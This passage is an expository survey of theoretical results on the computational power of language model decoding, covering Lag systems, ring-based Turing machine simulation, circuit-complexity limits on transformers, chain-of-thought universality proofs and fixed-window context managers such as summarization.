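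Wang (1963), in *Tag Systems and Lag Systems*, studied systems that look at more symbols and delete fewer. A Lag system matches the first few symbols of the string, adds an output that depends on all of them, and deletes only the first. Wang used Lag systems to simulate machines that keep their memory in a queue. Such a machine can print a 0 or a 1 at the right end, or delete the leftmost symbol and choose its next instruction accordingly. Two markers, b and e, enclose the memory, and their subscripts give the number of the current instruction. If instruction 1 is "print 0", the system needs these rules, in which x and y stand for 0 or 1:

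- b₁x → b₂x
- xy → y
- xe₁ → 0
- e₁b₂ → e₂

With 10 in memory, one pass over the string adds the 0 and moves on to instruction 2:

b₁10e₁ ⇒ 10e₁b₂1 ⇒ 0e₁b₂10 ⇒ e₁b₂100 ⇒ b₂100e₂

No rule here reads or writes more than two symbols. Wang proved that the halting problem is undecidable for some Lag systems of this size, whereas it is decidable for all systems that read only one symbol.

### Decoding through a window

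If a language model reads N tokens at a time and uses greedy decoding, its output depends only on those N tokens. In principle, we could run the model on every possible sequence of N tokens and record the results in a table with rows of the form "N-token pattern → output". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of two, the table would have ten billion rows. The table for a real model's window would be too large to write down, but it would still be finite, and each row would have the form of a Lag rule.

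The table does not settle which part of the text the model reads. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, compare three possibilities. Suppose that the text is abcd, the window holds two tokens, and x and y are new tokens:

| Kind of decoding | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | reads cd, adds x | reads dx |
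| Generalized | reads ab, adds x | reads bc |
| Extended | reads ab, adds xy | reads bc |

In standard decoding, the window stays at the end of the text. Once the text is longer than the window, the model no longer reads the beginning, so a and b in the example have no effect on anything it writes.

Generalized decoding starts the window at the front of the text and moves it forward by one token per step, while new tokens still go to the end. The model therefore eventually reads every token, including its own output. It never rereads tokens behind the window, so leaving them in the file has the same effect as deleting them. This makes generalized decoding a Lag system, which matches the first N tokens, adds an output at the end and deletes the first token. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini worked out this correspondence in 2024. As long as the whole text fits into the window, generalized and standard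 decoding give the same result.

In extended decoding, the model may write more than one token before the window moves. It ends each output with a special halt token, much as a chatbot ends its reply, and the system adds everything before the halt token to the text.

The model's weights are the same in all three cases. A small program around the model, a context manager in the sense of the first section, determines what the model reads. A later section compares the consequences of using other context managers. Greedy decoding also matters because a model that picks tokens at random has no fixed table.

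### Using the text as a ring

A Turing machine can move its head in both directions and overwrite any square it reaches, whereas a Lag system only reads at the front of its string and writes at the back. To simulate a Turing machine with a Lag system, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini treated the string as a ring. Each symbol read at the front is written at the back, possibly changed, so every symbol returns to the front. A marker on one of the symbols shows where the head is.

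Moving the marker to the left takes three rules, in which a capital letter stands for a symbol with the marker:

- xy → x
- xY → X
- Xy → x

Here x and y can be any symbols. The first rule sends an unmarked symbol to the back unchanged. The second gives the marker to a symbol whose right neighbour has it, and the third removes the marker from the symbol that had it. On a ring of four symbols with the head on c, the move takes three iterations, that is, three applications of a rule:

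abCd ⇒ bCda ⇒ CdaB ⇒ daBc

After the second iteration, two symbols are marked, and the third iteration removes the old marker. The result, daBc, is the original ring read from d, with the head on b instead of c. With n symbols, the move takes n − 1 iterations. If the same rules kept running, the marker would continue moving left, one place every n − 1 iterations. The full construction therefore uses one marker for a move in progress and another for a finished move.

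Moving a marker to the right is much harder. When b is at the front of the string, its right neighbour c is next to it in the window, so b can pick up a marker from c. When d is at the front, c has already gone to the back, and nothing in the window shows whether c had the marker. Under these rules, information therefore travels only to the left. But the string acts as a ring, so a marker can move one place to the right by making n − 1 moves to the left, where n is the number of symbols.

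A marker that travels round the ring also has to stop in the right place. Suppose the ring is abcde and the head has to move from d to e. An anchor marker stays on d to record the starting point. When a travelling marker reaches e, the window will come to contain d and e together, and the rules can then change the anchor on d. But nothing at e yet shows that it should become the new head position. A signal must travel there from d the long way round, through c, b and a, and an ordinary travelling marker would have left e by then.

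The construction therefore uses a fast marker and a slow one. The fast marker moves one place to the left every n − 1 iterations and completes a circuit of the ring in n(n − 1) iterations. The slow marker moves one place to the left only when the fast marker passes it, which happens once per circuit. When the slow marker reaches e, the anchor on d turns into the signal, and the slow marker waits on e until the signal arrives. For n = 5, a circuit takes 20 iterations, and the whole move goes as follows:

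| Iterations so far | Slow marker | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | on c | the anchor is in place on d |
| 25 | on b | the fast marker has finished one circuit |
| 45 | on a | the fast marker has finished a second circuit |
| 65 | on e | the slow marker is now to the right of the anchor |
| 86 | gone | the signal has reached e, which now has the head |

The start takes n iterations. The slow marker needs n − 2 circuits to reach its destination, the signal takes as long as one more circuit, and one last iteration finishes the move. A right move therefore takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 iterations, which is 86 for five symbols, compared with 4 for a left move. On a ring of a thousand symbols, a left move takes 999 iterations and a right move almost a billion.

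In the simulation of a complete Turing machine, each symbol on the ring combines a tape symbol, the machine's state if the head is there, and a position marker if there is one. When the symbol under the head reaches the front, a rule replaces its tape symbol and state according to the machine's transition table and starts the head's move. The ring then turns until the beginning of the tape is back at the front. Including these turns, on a ring of n symbols a machine step to the left takes 2n iterations and a step to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. For five symbols, that is 10 iterations to the left and 95 to the right.

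The definition of universality allows unlimited time, so these long running times don't affect it. For a language model, however, every iteration adds at least one symbol to the text. A model that simulated a single step to the right on a thousand-symbol tape in this way would have to write about a billion symbols, so the construction isn't a practical way to compute.

### Rules that make the string longer

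Each rule for moving the marker deletes one symbol and adds one, so the length of the ring never changes. These rules are enough for Lag systems with two-symbol patterns and one-symbol outputs to simulate any deterministic linear bounded automaton that stays on the squares of its input. This is the first half of the theorem of Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini.

These systems can do no more than that, even with longer patterns. If every rule adds exactly one symbol, the length of the string never changes. A linear bounded automaton can therefore simulate the system, and its halting problem is decidable by the counting argument of the previous section. A model with a million-token window that works through a longer text in generalized decoding, adding one token per step, is therefore no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton, although it may have far more room to work in than a system with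 a two-token window.

The second half of the theorem removes the limit by letting some rules output two symbols. The symbol # marks the end of the tape. When the head moves right onto #, a rule replaces it with a blank with the head on it, followed by a new #. This lengthens the ring by one symbol, giving the machine a new square to work on. With these rules, Lag systems with two-symbol patterns can simulate every Turing machine.

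The same boundary separates type-1 from type-0 grammars, except that a grammar, as in the proof by Das, runs the machine backwards. The rule that adds a blank square then turns two symbols into one, and type-1 grammars may not have rules that shorten the string. A machine that never lengthens its string thus corresponds to a grammar that never shortens one. The match is not quite exact for type-1 grammars, because lag systems are deterministic. The question of whether lag systems with one-symbol outputs can recognize every type-1 language is equivalent to Kuroda's open question about linear bounded automata.

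A result in Wang's paper seems to contradict the theorem. Wang proved that the halting problem is decidable for any Lag system in which every rule outputs at least one symbol, and every rule in the 2024 construction outputs one or two.

The difference lies in how the systems halt. Wang assumed a rule for every possible pattern. Such a system halts only when its string becomes shorter than a pattern. If no rule shortens the string, the system never halts, so its halting problem is trivially decidable. A universal Lag system with a rule for every pattern must therefore have at least one rule with an empty output, according to *Lag system* on Esolang, a wiki on unusual programming languages. The 2024 construction leaves some patterns without a rule and halts when one of them reaches the front.

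Another part of Wang's result does carry over. Without shortening rules, we can always decide whether one given string eventually leads to another, by running the system until it halts, repeats a string or produces one longer than the target. But we can't always decide whether the system will halt, because the string may grow to any length first. Similarly, the padded grammars of the previous section kept all their scratch work, and the hard question was how much of it there would be.

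The construction does not require a transformer. The table of a Lag system with two-symbol patterns and one-symbol outputs is a 3-gram model, which predicts each token from the two before it. With generalized decoding, 3-gram models can therefore simulate any linear bounded automaton that stays on its input. To produce a second output symbol, the model must condition on the first as well as on the two-symbol pattern, which takes a 4-gram model. With extended decoding, a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine. Universality in this sense is a property of the decoding loop together with a suitable table, and it is weak evidence of a model's other capabilities.

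### The universal rule tables

Applying the construction to a universal Turing machine gives one fixed Lag system that can run any program. Showing that a particular model can act as this system requires checking every rule, so the system should have few rules. The construction therefore uses a very small universal machine from *Four Small Universal Turing Machines* (Neary and Woods, 2009). The machine has 15 states and 2 tape symbols, so its transition table has only 30 entries, one of which tells it to halt. It can be this small because it simulates a variant of Post's tag systems instead of simulating other Turing machines directly. A language model that followed the Lag system's rules would be simulating a Turing machine that simulates a kind of tag system.

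| Version | Rules | Symbols | Rules with two output symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,027 | 262 | 16 |
| 2026 | 1,857 | 249 | 14 |

The second version, by Lewandowski and colleagues, uses the same universal machine. The machine's 29 working entries become well over a thousand rules, mainly because of the right move. The table has to repeat the rules for the fast marker, the slow marker and the signal for each state the machine can enter by moving right, and for each pair of neighbouring tape symbols.

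The 14 rules with two outputs are the only ones that lengthen the string. The other 1,843 rules alone could simulate the universal machine only until it needed more tape than it started with.

With 249 symbols there are 62,001 possible two-symbol patterns, and the table has rules for about 3 per cent of them. The others never occur in a correct simulation, except those at which the machine halts. A model that gets all 1,857 rules right can therefore simulate the machine correctly for any number of steps, whatever it would do with the remaining patterns. The whole table also fits in a prompt, which made it possible to test real models on every rule, as a later section describes.

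## Proofs that a chain of thought makes transformers universal

The Lag systems of the previous section don't need a transformer, and they are slow because each rule reads only two symbols. A transformer can attend to its entire text, so it can simulate a Turing machine with one token per step. It needs a chain of thought to do this. A transformer that has to answer at once can solve far fewer problems.

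### What a single pass can compute

In a single pass, each layer computes its results for all positions in parallel. A longer input requires more computation in each layer but adds no layers. Theorists therefore compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path, so it measures how many operations have to happen one after another.

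The closest match is a circuit made of threshold gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number k. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with one circuit for each input length n, where the number of gates may grow polynomially with n but the depth must stay the same. These circuits can sort, multiply and divide, according to a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* The definition usually also requires a simple program that prints the circuit for any given n. Without this requirement, one could choose the circuits so that the nth circuit accepts exactly if the nth Turing machine halts.

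Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single pass stays within TC⁰ if the model's precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length n. That is enough precision to number the positions, since 20 bits can distinguish a million of them. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a constant-depth circuit. Attention needs products, a sum over at most n positions and a division, all of which are in TC⁰. The remaining functions, such as the small network that transforms each vector, receive only about c·log n bits, for some constant c. There are about nᶜ such inputs, so a polynomial-size circuit can store all the answers in a table. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit also has constant depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far higher than is practical to compute with.

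Several larger classes contain TC⁰. Each class in this table contains the one above it, and the last column gives one of its hardest problems:

| Class | Definition | One of the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| NC¹ | circuits with two-input gates and depth proportional to log n | tracking five objects through a list of swaps |
| L | machines with logarithmic memory | whether two points in a network are connected |
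| NL | the same, but nondeterministic | the same, if every link is one-way |
| P | machines that run in polynomial time | whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string |

Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than all of these classes. If so, a single pass can't solve any of the problems in the last column for inputs of every length, because each is among the hardest in its class, and solving it in TC⁰ would put the whole class in TC⁰. The permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant without the minus signs, has been proven to lie outside TC⁰, so at least one limit doesn't depend on a conjecture.

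The first problem in the table is a regular language. Suppose five cups stand in a row and the input is a list of swaps. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can read the list and tell whether the cups end up in their original order. A transformer probably can't do this in a single pass for lists of every length. But threshold circuits can easily recognize n a's followed by n b's and n c's, which no pushdown automaton can do, because the circuits can count and compare. The Chomsky hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to what a transformer can do in one pass.

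Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limit applies only to long enough inputs, so it doesn't prevent a large model from handling a list of ten swaps. The limit also doesn't cover a model that reads its own output.

### Parity

The parity problem asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. It is in TC⁰, since a circuit can use a pair of threshold gates for each odd k to test whether the number of 1s is exactly k. Transformers with some kinds of attention nevertheless can't solve it. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied hard attention, in which each attention head copies the value from the one position whose key matches best instead of mixing all the values.

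Hahn proved that for any such transformer and every long enough input length, one can fix a tenth of the bits so that the output depends on at most c of the others, where c doesn't grow with the length. The proof goes through the layers one at a time. At each layer, it fixes a few more input bits so that the heads attend to them and almost nothing else. With a million bits and c = 50, for example, almost 900,000 of the free bits would have no effect on the output. Flipping any one of those changes the parity but not the output, so the model must be wrong on one of the two strings.

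The same method shows that these transformers can't check whether brackets match. They can check whether a string consists only of 1s, because a single 0 rules that out and one attention head can detect a 0 anywhere in the string.

The limits of ordinary softmax attention are less clear. Hahn also found that, under assumptions about how smoothly the network's functions behave, the model's confidence in its answer falls towards that of a coin toss as the strings get longer. But Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a softmax transformer that recognizes parity with perfect accuracy. Its position vectors include a number that alternates between 1 and −1. The model computes the share of 1s by averaging and uses the alternating sign to determine whether the number of 1s is odd. With layer normalization, a standard component that rescales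 each vector to a fixed size, they could also make the model as confident as they liked.

### Simulating a Turing machine

*Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) gave the first proof that transformers can simulate every Turing machine. It extends work the three presented in 2019. A simplified version of the proof appears in *Transformers with intermediate steps*, a chapter of University of Notre Dame course notes, and in the accompanying slides, *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024).

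A model needs to write down only what changed at each step, rather than the whole tape as in the first section. Each token in the chain of thought records one step of the machine as a triple of the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. Because a machine has finitely many states and symbols, the vocabulary of triples is finite too.

To produce the next token, the model has to do four things in a single pass:

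1. Read the machine's current state from the latest token.
2. Add up all the moves so far, which gives the position of the head.
3. Find the latest earlier step at which the head was on the same square, and take the symbol written then. If there was none, use the input symbol on that square, or a blank if the square is outside the input.
4. Look up the state and the symbol in the transition table, and write the result as a new triple.

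The following machine adds 1 to a binary number. It starts on the last digit in state c (for "carry"), turns 1s into 0s until it can write a 1, and then returns to the last digit in state b (for "back").

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 | If the square is blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | write 1, move right, go to b | write 0, move left, stay in c | write 1, move right, go to b |
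| b | write 0, move right, stay in b | (no entry) | leave it blank, move left, halt |

We number the squares from the last digit, which is square 0, with negative numbers to its left. On input 11, which is 3 in binary, the machine takes six steps:

| Step | State | Square | Latest earlier step on this square | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0 | none | 1, from the input | (c, 0, left) |
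| 2 | c | −1 | none | 1, from the input | (c, 0, left) |
| 3 | c | −2 | none | blank | (b, 1, right) |
| 4 | b | −1 | step 2 | 0 | (b, 0, right) |
| 5 | b | 0 | step 1 | 0 | (b, 0, right) |
| 6 | b | 1 | none | blank | (halt, blank, left) |

At step 4, the moves so far are left, left and right, so the head is on square −1. The input still shows a 1 there, and the model can't erase it. The correct symbol is the 0 written at step 2, which the model finds only by looking up that earlier token. At step 5, the model does the same for square 0.

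After the machine halts, the model can use the same kind of lookup to write out the tape from left to right. This gives 100, which is binary for 4. If a machine never halts, the model keeps writing triples and never gives an answer.

### How attention does the lookups

The state and the transition table are easy to simulate, because a small network can compute any function with finitely many possible inputs. Finding the head and reading the square under it require attention.

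If all keys are equal, attention gives every earlier token the same weight and returns the average of their values. The average of the moves is the head's position divided by the number of moves, so the model still has to undo the division. The course notes do this by treating the position vectors as a lookup table. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses layer normalization instead. The three moves before step 4 average −1/3, and the single move before step 2 averages −1. The model pairs each average with 1 divided by the number of moves, which gives (−1/3, 1/3) and (−1, 1). Both pairs point in the same direction, so normalization makes them identical, which shows that the head was on the same square at both steps.

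To find the latest earlier visit, the construction in the course notes gives each earlier step j a score. If hᵢ is the head's square at the current step i, and hⱼ its square at step j, a slightly simplified version of the score is

score(i, j) = 2hᵢhⱼ − hⱼ² + j/(2i)

This is the dot product of a query, (2hᵢ, −1, 1/(2i)), and a key, (hⱼ, hⱼ², j), as attention requires. The sum of the first two terms is largest when hⱼ = hᵢ and at least 1 less for any other square. The last term is larger for later steps but always below 1/2, so it can only break ties between visits to the same square.

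Suppose the adding machine began another addition instead of halting. Step 7 would then be on square 0, which the head also visited at steps 1 and 5. Step 1 scores 0.07, step 5 scores 0.36, and all the others score below zero. Hard attention correctly picks step 5, the more recent visit.

Softmax attention with the same scores would give step 5 only about 36 per cent of the weight, and the rest would go to symbols from other squares or from an older visit. Multiplying all the scores by a large number would put more weight on step 5, but no fixed multiplier works for texts of every length, because the tie-breaking term separates two neighbouring steps by only 1/(2i), which shrinks as the text grows. This is why these proofs assume hard attention. They use a version that shares the weight equally among tied positions, which lets it compute averages. Hahn's impossibility proof doesn't apply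 to this version.

### From universality to running time

Pérez and colleagues made several unrealistic assumptions. Their model does exact arithmetic on fractions of any length, its position vectors contain n, 1/n and 1/n², and its attention uses a non-standard way of comparing queries with keys. It also uses a separate encoder network to read the input. The exact arithmetic is less unrealistic than it sounds, because a computation of T steps only needs numbers with about log T bits.

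They also argued that precision can't stay fixed. A fixed number of bits allows only finitely many position vectors, so in a long enough input two positions share the same one. Swapping the symbols at those two positions then can't be detected from the encoder's output, so the model can't solve problems in which the order of the symbols matters everywhere.

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 construction removes the encoder and needs no position vectors at all, but it still uses hard attention. It makes two small changes to the standard design. One lets the model apply layer normalization to a selected part of a vector instead of the whole. The other hides the current token from attention, so that the search for an earlier visit doesn't find the current step. (The course notes avoid the second change by storing the previous square with each token.)

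They also proved limits in the other direction, which relate the length of the chain of thought to the difficulty of the problem:

| Tokens before the answer | What the model can recognize |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | at most problems in L |
| proportional to n | all regular languages, but nothing beyond type 1 |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

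A model that tracks five cups can write down their order after each swap, using one token per swap. A model can simulate any other finite automaton the same way, which is why the third row includes the regular languages.

The limits come from simulating the transformer on an ordinary machine. To simulate a transformer that writes t tokens, the machine has to store those tokens, but it can recompute each pass from scratch with only logarithmic extra memory, because a single pass is in TC⁰ and therefore in L. If t is proportional to n, the memory is too, so a linear bounded automaton can run the simulation, and such models recognize only type-1 languages. The simulation takes about (n + t)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each of the n + t passes combines at most n + t earlier positions. A chain of thought proportional to n therefore can't handle all context-free languages unless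 they can all be recognized in roughly n² steps, which is faster than any known method.

With polynomially many chain-of-thought tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, given suitable weights. A transformer can simulate any polynomial-time machine with one token per step, and a polynomial-time machine can simulate the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a class of transformers and a standard complexity class. They note that it doesn't imply that a model can learn such weights.

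### One model for every program

In the constructions so far, each Turing machine needs its own transformer, with the transition table built into the weights. A chatbot instead uses the same weights for every task, and the prompt determines what it does. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that one fixed transformer, like Turing's universal machine, can compute every computable function if the prompt contains a suitable program.

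The programs run on a machine with two tapes, A and B, which hold only 0s and 1s. An instruction can move a head by one square, write a symbol, halt, or jump to another instruction if the scanned square holds a certain symbol. The system uses 23 tokens. Programs can be any length, so there can't be a separate token for every instruction number. A jump specifies how far to go by repeating a sign, so five plus signs mean five instructions forward.

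The chain of thought lists the instructions as the model carries them out, including whether each jump took place. From this list the model can work out its place in the program and the contents of both tapes. The system translates the input into moves and writes too, as if the program had already put it on tape A, so the model needs no special way to handle it. For example, a 0 in the input has the code 10, which becomes "left, left, write 1". The skipped square already holds the 0, because blank squares hold 0.

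A program for a machine with two tapes needs a number of tokens proportional to the machine's running time t. A machine with more tapes must first be converted, which raises the number of tokens to about t·log t. The construction uses about log(n + t) bits of precision, as the earlier ones do. The normalization trick needs those bits because the vectors for large numbers point in almost the same direction. The normalized vectors for squares 1,000 and 1,001 have a dot product about 5 × 10⁻¹³ less than 1, the value for equal squares, and representing that difference takes about 40 bits.

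### Fixed precision and shorter windows

In all of these constructions, the window must hold the entire record of the computation. A machine that runs for a billion steps on a thousand squares needs a window of a billion tokens, although its tape would fit in a thousand tokens.

Li and Wang (2025) proved that a transformer with constant precision can simulate any Turing machine if its window is proportional to the memory the machine uses. Their proof uses the ring from the previous section with standard decoding. Each new token is a copy of the oldest token in the window, changed where necessary, and the oldest token then leaves the window.

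Moves to the right were slow in the earlier construction because a window of two symbols never contains what the system has just written. A window that covers the whole ring contains both the front symbol and the one just written. When the head's symbol comes to the front, the model can mark the new token to show that the head is moving right, and on the next step it reads this mark and places the head on the next symbol. To move the head left, the model looks one symbol ahead. Each step of the machine therefore takes one turn of the ring, or a thousand tokens for a tape of a thousand squares.

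The model only has to distinguish the newest and oldest tokens in the window, so a few bits of position information are enough. Every token becomes the oldest in turn, so the model reads the symbols in order even though it can't number them. Pérez and colleagues' argument against fixed precision therefore doesn't apply.

A second paper by Li and Wang, at ICLR 2026, reduces the tokens needed per step from s, the number of squares, to about sᶜ. The exponent c can be any positive number, but smaller values need a larger transformer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a finite-precision result that falls short of universality, in which a chain of thought lets a transformer of constant depth solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

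Summaries are another way to keep the window short. Suppose the model records s steps as triples and writes a summary consisting of the current tape, with the state next to the head's symbol. The context manager then discards everything before the summary, which serves as the input for the next s steps. Writing the summary takes about s tokens, so the simulation uses about two tokens per machine step. The window holds at most the old summary, s triples and the new summary, or about 3s tokens. Position numbers restart after each summary, so the required precision grows with log s rather than with the running time.

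### Softmax attention

Real transformers use softmax, but for several years there was no proof that softmax transformers with a chain of thought are universal. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves it by simulating counter machines, which avoids the problem of finding one particular token. A counter machine has a finite number of states and a few counters, each holding a whole number. It can add to a counter, subtract from it and test whether it is zero. Counter machines can simulate Turing machines by using Minsky's encoding of a tape as a single number, described in the previous section.

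Each token in the chain of thought records one transition of the counter machine. To find the current value of a counter, the model counts how often each transition has occurred and adds up their effects. Softmax attention suits this counting because equal weights give the share of tokens of each kind, whatever their order.

Jiang and colleagues wrote the construction in C-RASP ("Counting RASP"), a small programming language whose programs can all be turned into softmax transformers. A C-RASP condition can test what the current token is, count the positions so far at which another condition holds, compare sums of such counts, and combine tests with "and", "or" and "not". With a chain of thought, a program is a list of rules that each say which token to write if a condition holds. Two tokens, which we can call T and Y, are enough to recognize strings with an even number of a's:

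- Write T if the number of a's minus twice the number of T's is greater than 0.
- Write Y, and accept, if the number of a's minus twice the number of T's is 0.

For aaaa, the difference is 4, then 2, then 0, so the model writes T, T and Y. For aaa, it is 3, then 1, then −1. No rule applies at −1, so the model rejects the string.

Counting is enough to recognize every recursively enumerable language over one letter, and every such language in which the order of the letters doesn't matter. It isn't enough to recognize palindromes, which are strings that read the same backwards. To check a palindrome of 80 letters, the model must compare the second half with the first. With a two-letter alphabet, there are about a trillion possible first halves. But a C-RASP program has only a fixed number of counts, and each count over the first half is at most 40. Three counts have fewer than 70,000 possible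 combinations, so many different halves give the same counts. For long enough strings, the same happens with any fixed number of counts.

The solution is to use relative positions, which make the weight of a token depend on where it stands relative to the current one. A fixed rule uses the binary digits of j after the first 0 to determine whether a token at position i counts when the model is at position j. The model writes filler tokens until these digits have a 1 exactly where the input has an a, and then does the same for each of the other letters. For the input ba, the digits must be 01, so the model stops the first round of filler when the text is 9 tokens long, which is 1001 in binary. The length of the text now encodes the positions of the a's, and the counter machine can start from this number.

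This encoding is extremely slow. An input of 20 letters that ends in the letter *a* needs more than two million filler tokens before the counter machine takes its first step, and a counter machine may then need exponentially more steps than the Turing machine it replaces. Jiang and colleagues left efficiency to future work. Their attention scores also include a factor of log n, so attention becomes sharper as the text gets longer, although the model's weights stay the same.

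In return, they obtained a result about learning that the other constructions lack. Any language with a program of this kind is learnable in an idealized sense, meaning that a procedure that prefers simple transformers and is given all inputs up to some sufficient length finds a model that is correct at every length. A later section describes their experiments training small transformers on related problems.

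### Comparing the costs

In this table, n is the length of the input, t is the number of steps the Turing machine takes, and s is the number of squares it uses. The entries omit constant factors. In every row the window grows with the input or the computation, so these results are about scaling families. The next section discusses this limitation.

| Construction | Attention | Window | Bits per number | Tokens per machine step |
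|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | hard | n + t | log t | 1 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | n + t | log(n + t) | 1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | hard | n + t·log t | log(n + t) | 1 for two tapes, otherwise log t |
| Li and Wang (2025) | hard | s | constant | s |
| Li and Wang (2026) | hard | s | constant | sᶜ, for any c > 0 |
| Triples with summaries | hard | s | log s | 1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | no bound given | constant for the weights | no bound given |

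For the machine that takes a billion steps on a thousand squares, a complete record needs a window of a billion tokens and position numbers of about 30 bits. The ring needs a window of about a thousand tokens and position numbers of only a few bits, but the model has to write a trillion tokens in total. With summaries, the window is about 3,000 tokens, the position numbers have about 12 bits, and the model writes about two billion tokens in total.

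## Proofs about a model of fixed size

All the constructions in the previous section need a window that grows with the input or the computation. A model in use has a fixed window, precision and set of weights, however long the text is. In several papers from 2026, the computational power of such a model ranges from that of a finite automaton to that of a Turing machine, depending mostly on the context manager.

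### Fixed systems and scaling families

*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, ICML, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the claim that transformers are Turing-complete. The claim can be about a scaling family, in which the window or the precision grows with the length of the input or the computation, so in effect a different model handles each length. It can also be about a fixed system, which has three parts that never change: a transformer with a window of N tokens, a decoding rule such as greedy decoding, and a context manager. The manager stores a string, which starts as the input and is the only thing that can get longer. At each step, the manager gives the model at most N tokens to read, then updates the string with the token the model produces.

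They compare a scaling family to a family of Boolean circuits, which has a separate circuit for each input length. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a Turing machine decides a language in T(n) steps, then for every n some circuit with about T(n)² gates decides it for inputs of length n. This doesn't make any single circuit universal. Similarly, a proof that a large enough transformer exists for every length establishes how much window and precision a simulation needs, but doesn't make any one transformer universal.

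Cui and colleagues then sort fourteen earlier papers by their assumptions. All fourteen let the window grow, and twelve also let the precision grow. One of the two exceptions is Li and Wang's 2025 construction, whose window is as long as the tape. Two further works keep the transformer fixed and change the loop around it: Schuurmans's 2023 proposal to give a model external memory, and the Lag-system construction of Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini.

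The paper by Cui and colleagues grew out of Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, published in 2023 and revised in October 2024. Akhlaghpour reviews sixteen papers and finds five with incorrect claims of universality, eight whose universal models differ from real transformers in essential ways, and three that readers could mistake for such claims, with some papers in more than one group. Cui and colleagues added the formal definitions and the observation that the context manager can change the power of the whole system.

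The circuit comparison is unfair to some of the earlier proofs. Theorists usually require that one simple program can print all the circuits of a family, and the construction by Qiu and colleagues meets a similar requirement. Its weights never change. Only the length of the text and the number of digits in the calculations grow, and they follow a fixed rule. The construction is therefore one finite description that works for every length, much like a program on a computer that keeps getting more memory. Cui and colleagues are right that nobody runs language models this way.

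### Summarizing old text

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have a command that replaces part of a long conversation with a summary. Cui and colleagues study a simple version. While the stored string has fewer than N − 1 tokens, the model reads all of it and adds one token. Once the string reaches N − 1 tokens, the manager gives the model a special instruction token followed by the first N − 1 tokens of the string. The model writes a summary, which replaces those tokens.

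A machine with a fixed amount of memory can simulate this system. It reads the input once, from left to right, and copies tokens onto a work tape until the tape holds N − 1 of them. It then runs the model on these tokens, replaces them with the summary and reads on. The manager has discarded the original tokens, so the machine never has to go back to them. Since the work tape has a fixed length, the machine has finitely many configurations, which makes it a finite automaton. The system can therefore recognize only regular languages, even if the decoding rule allows a choice between several tokens.

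One language out of its reach is the set of strings x#x, in which the same string of 0s and 1s appears on both sides of a marker. Suppose that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the window holds 18, and a summary is a single token. There are 131,072 strings of 17 bits but only 100,000 possible summaries, so two different strings x and y must have the same summary s. The system now receives two inputs:

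- x#x, which it should accept, becomes s#x after the first summary.
- y#x, which it should reject, also becomes s#x.

From then on the two computations are identical, so the system gives the wrong answer to one of the inputs. Allowing longer summaries only increases the input length at which this must happen. If the system has to compress x into at most 100 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible summaries, so two strings of 1,661 bits must share one. The system fails on palindromes and binary addition for the same reason.

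The previous section showed how to simulate any Turing machine with summaries, but the window was about three times as long as the tape. With a window of constant size, a summary can describe only a tape of limited length.

Having another model write the summaries doesn't help. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a model with 2 billion parameters that compresses the running context of other agents. A better summarizer can matter a great deal in practice, but two fixed models together are still a finite automaton if the summary has a maximum length and the manager discards the original.

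The automaton can be enormous, however. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, the window has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. The theorem doesn't prevent the model from comparing the two halves of x#x correctly as long as the string fits into the window. It applies only to text longer than the window.

### Reading at the front and writing at the end

The second manager Cui and colleagues analyse is the generalized decoding described in an earlier section. It adds one token to the end of the string for each token it deletes from the front. A system with this manager is no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton.

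Conversely, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini proved that a suitable table and a window of two tokens are enough to simulate any deterministic linear bounded automaton. Cui and colleagues proved that a transformer can store any such table in one layer with ordinary softmax attention and constant precision.

Suppose the window contains the tokens a and b. The vector at b must contain information about both tokens before the model can look up the pair. One attention head gives 73 per cent of its weight to a and 27 per cent to b, and another does the reverse. These percentages come from e/(e + 1), where e is 2.718…, because the scores in each head differ by exactly 1. Neither head returns a clean copy of either token, but the model can undo the mixing:

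a = (e · first output − second output) / (e − 1)

A similar formula recovers b. The small network after the attention step has one unit for every possible pair of tokens, and only the unit for (a, b) is active. The output layer maps each unit to the correct next token. A vocabulary of 249 symbols, the size of the most recent universal table, needs 62,001 units.

This blurring is harmless because, unlike in the proofs about growing windows, there are only ever two tokens to separate.

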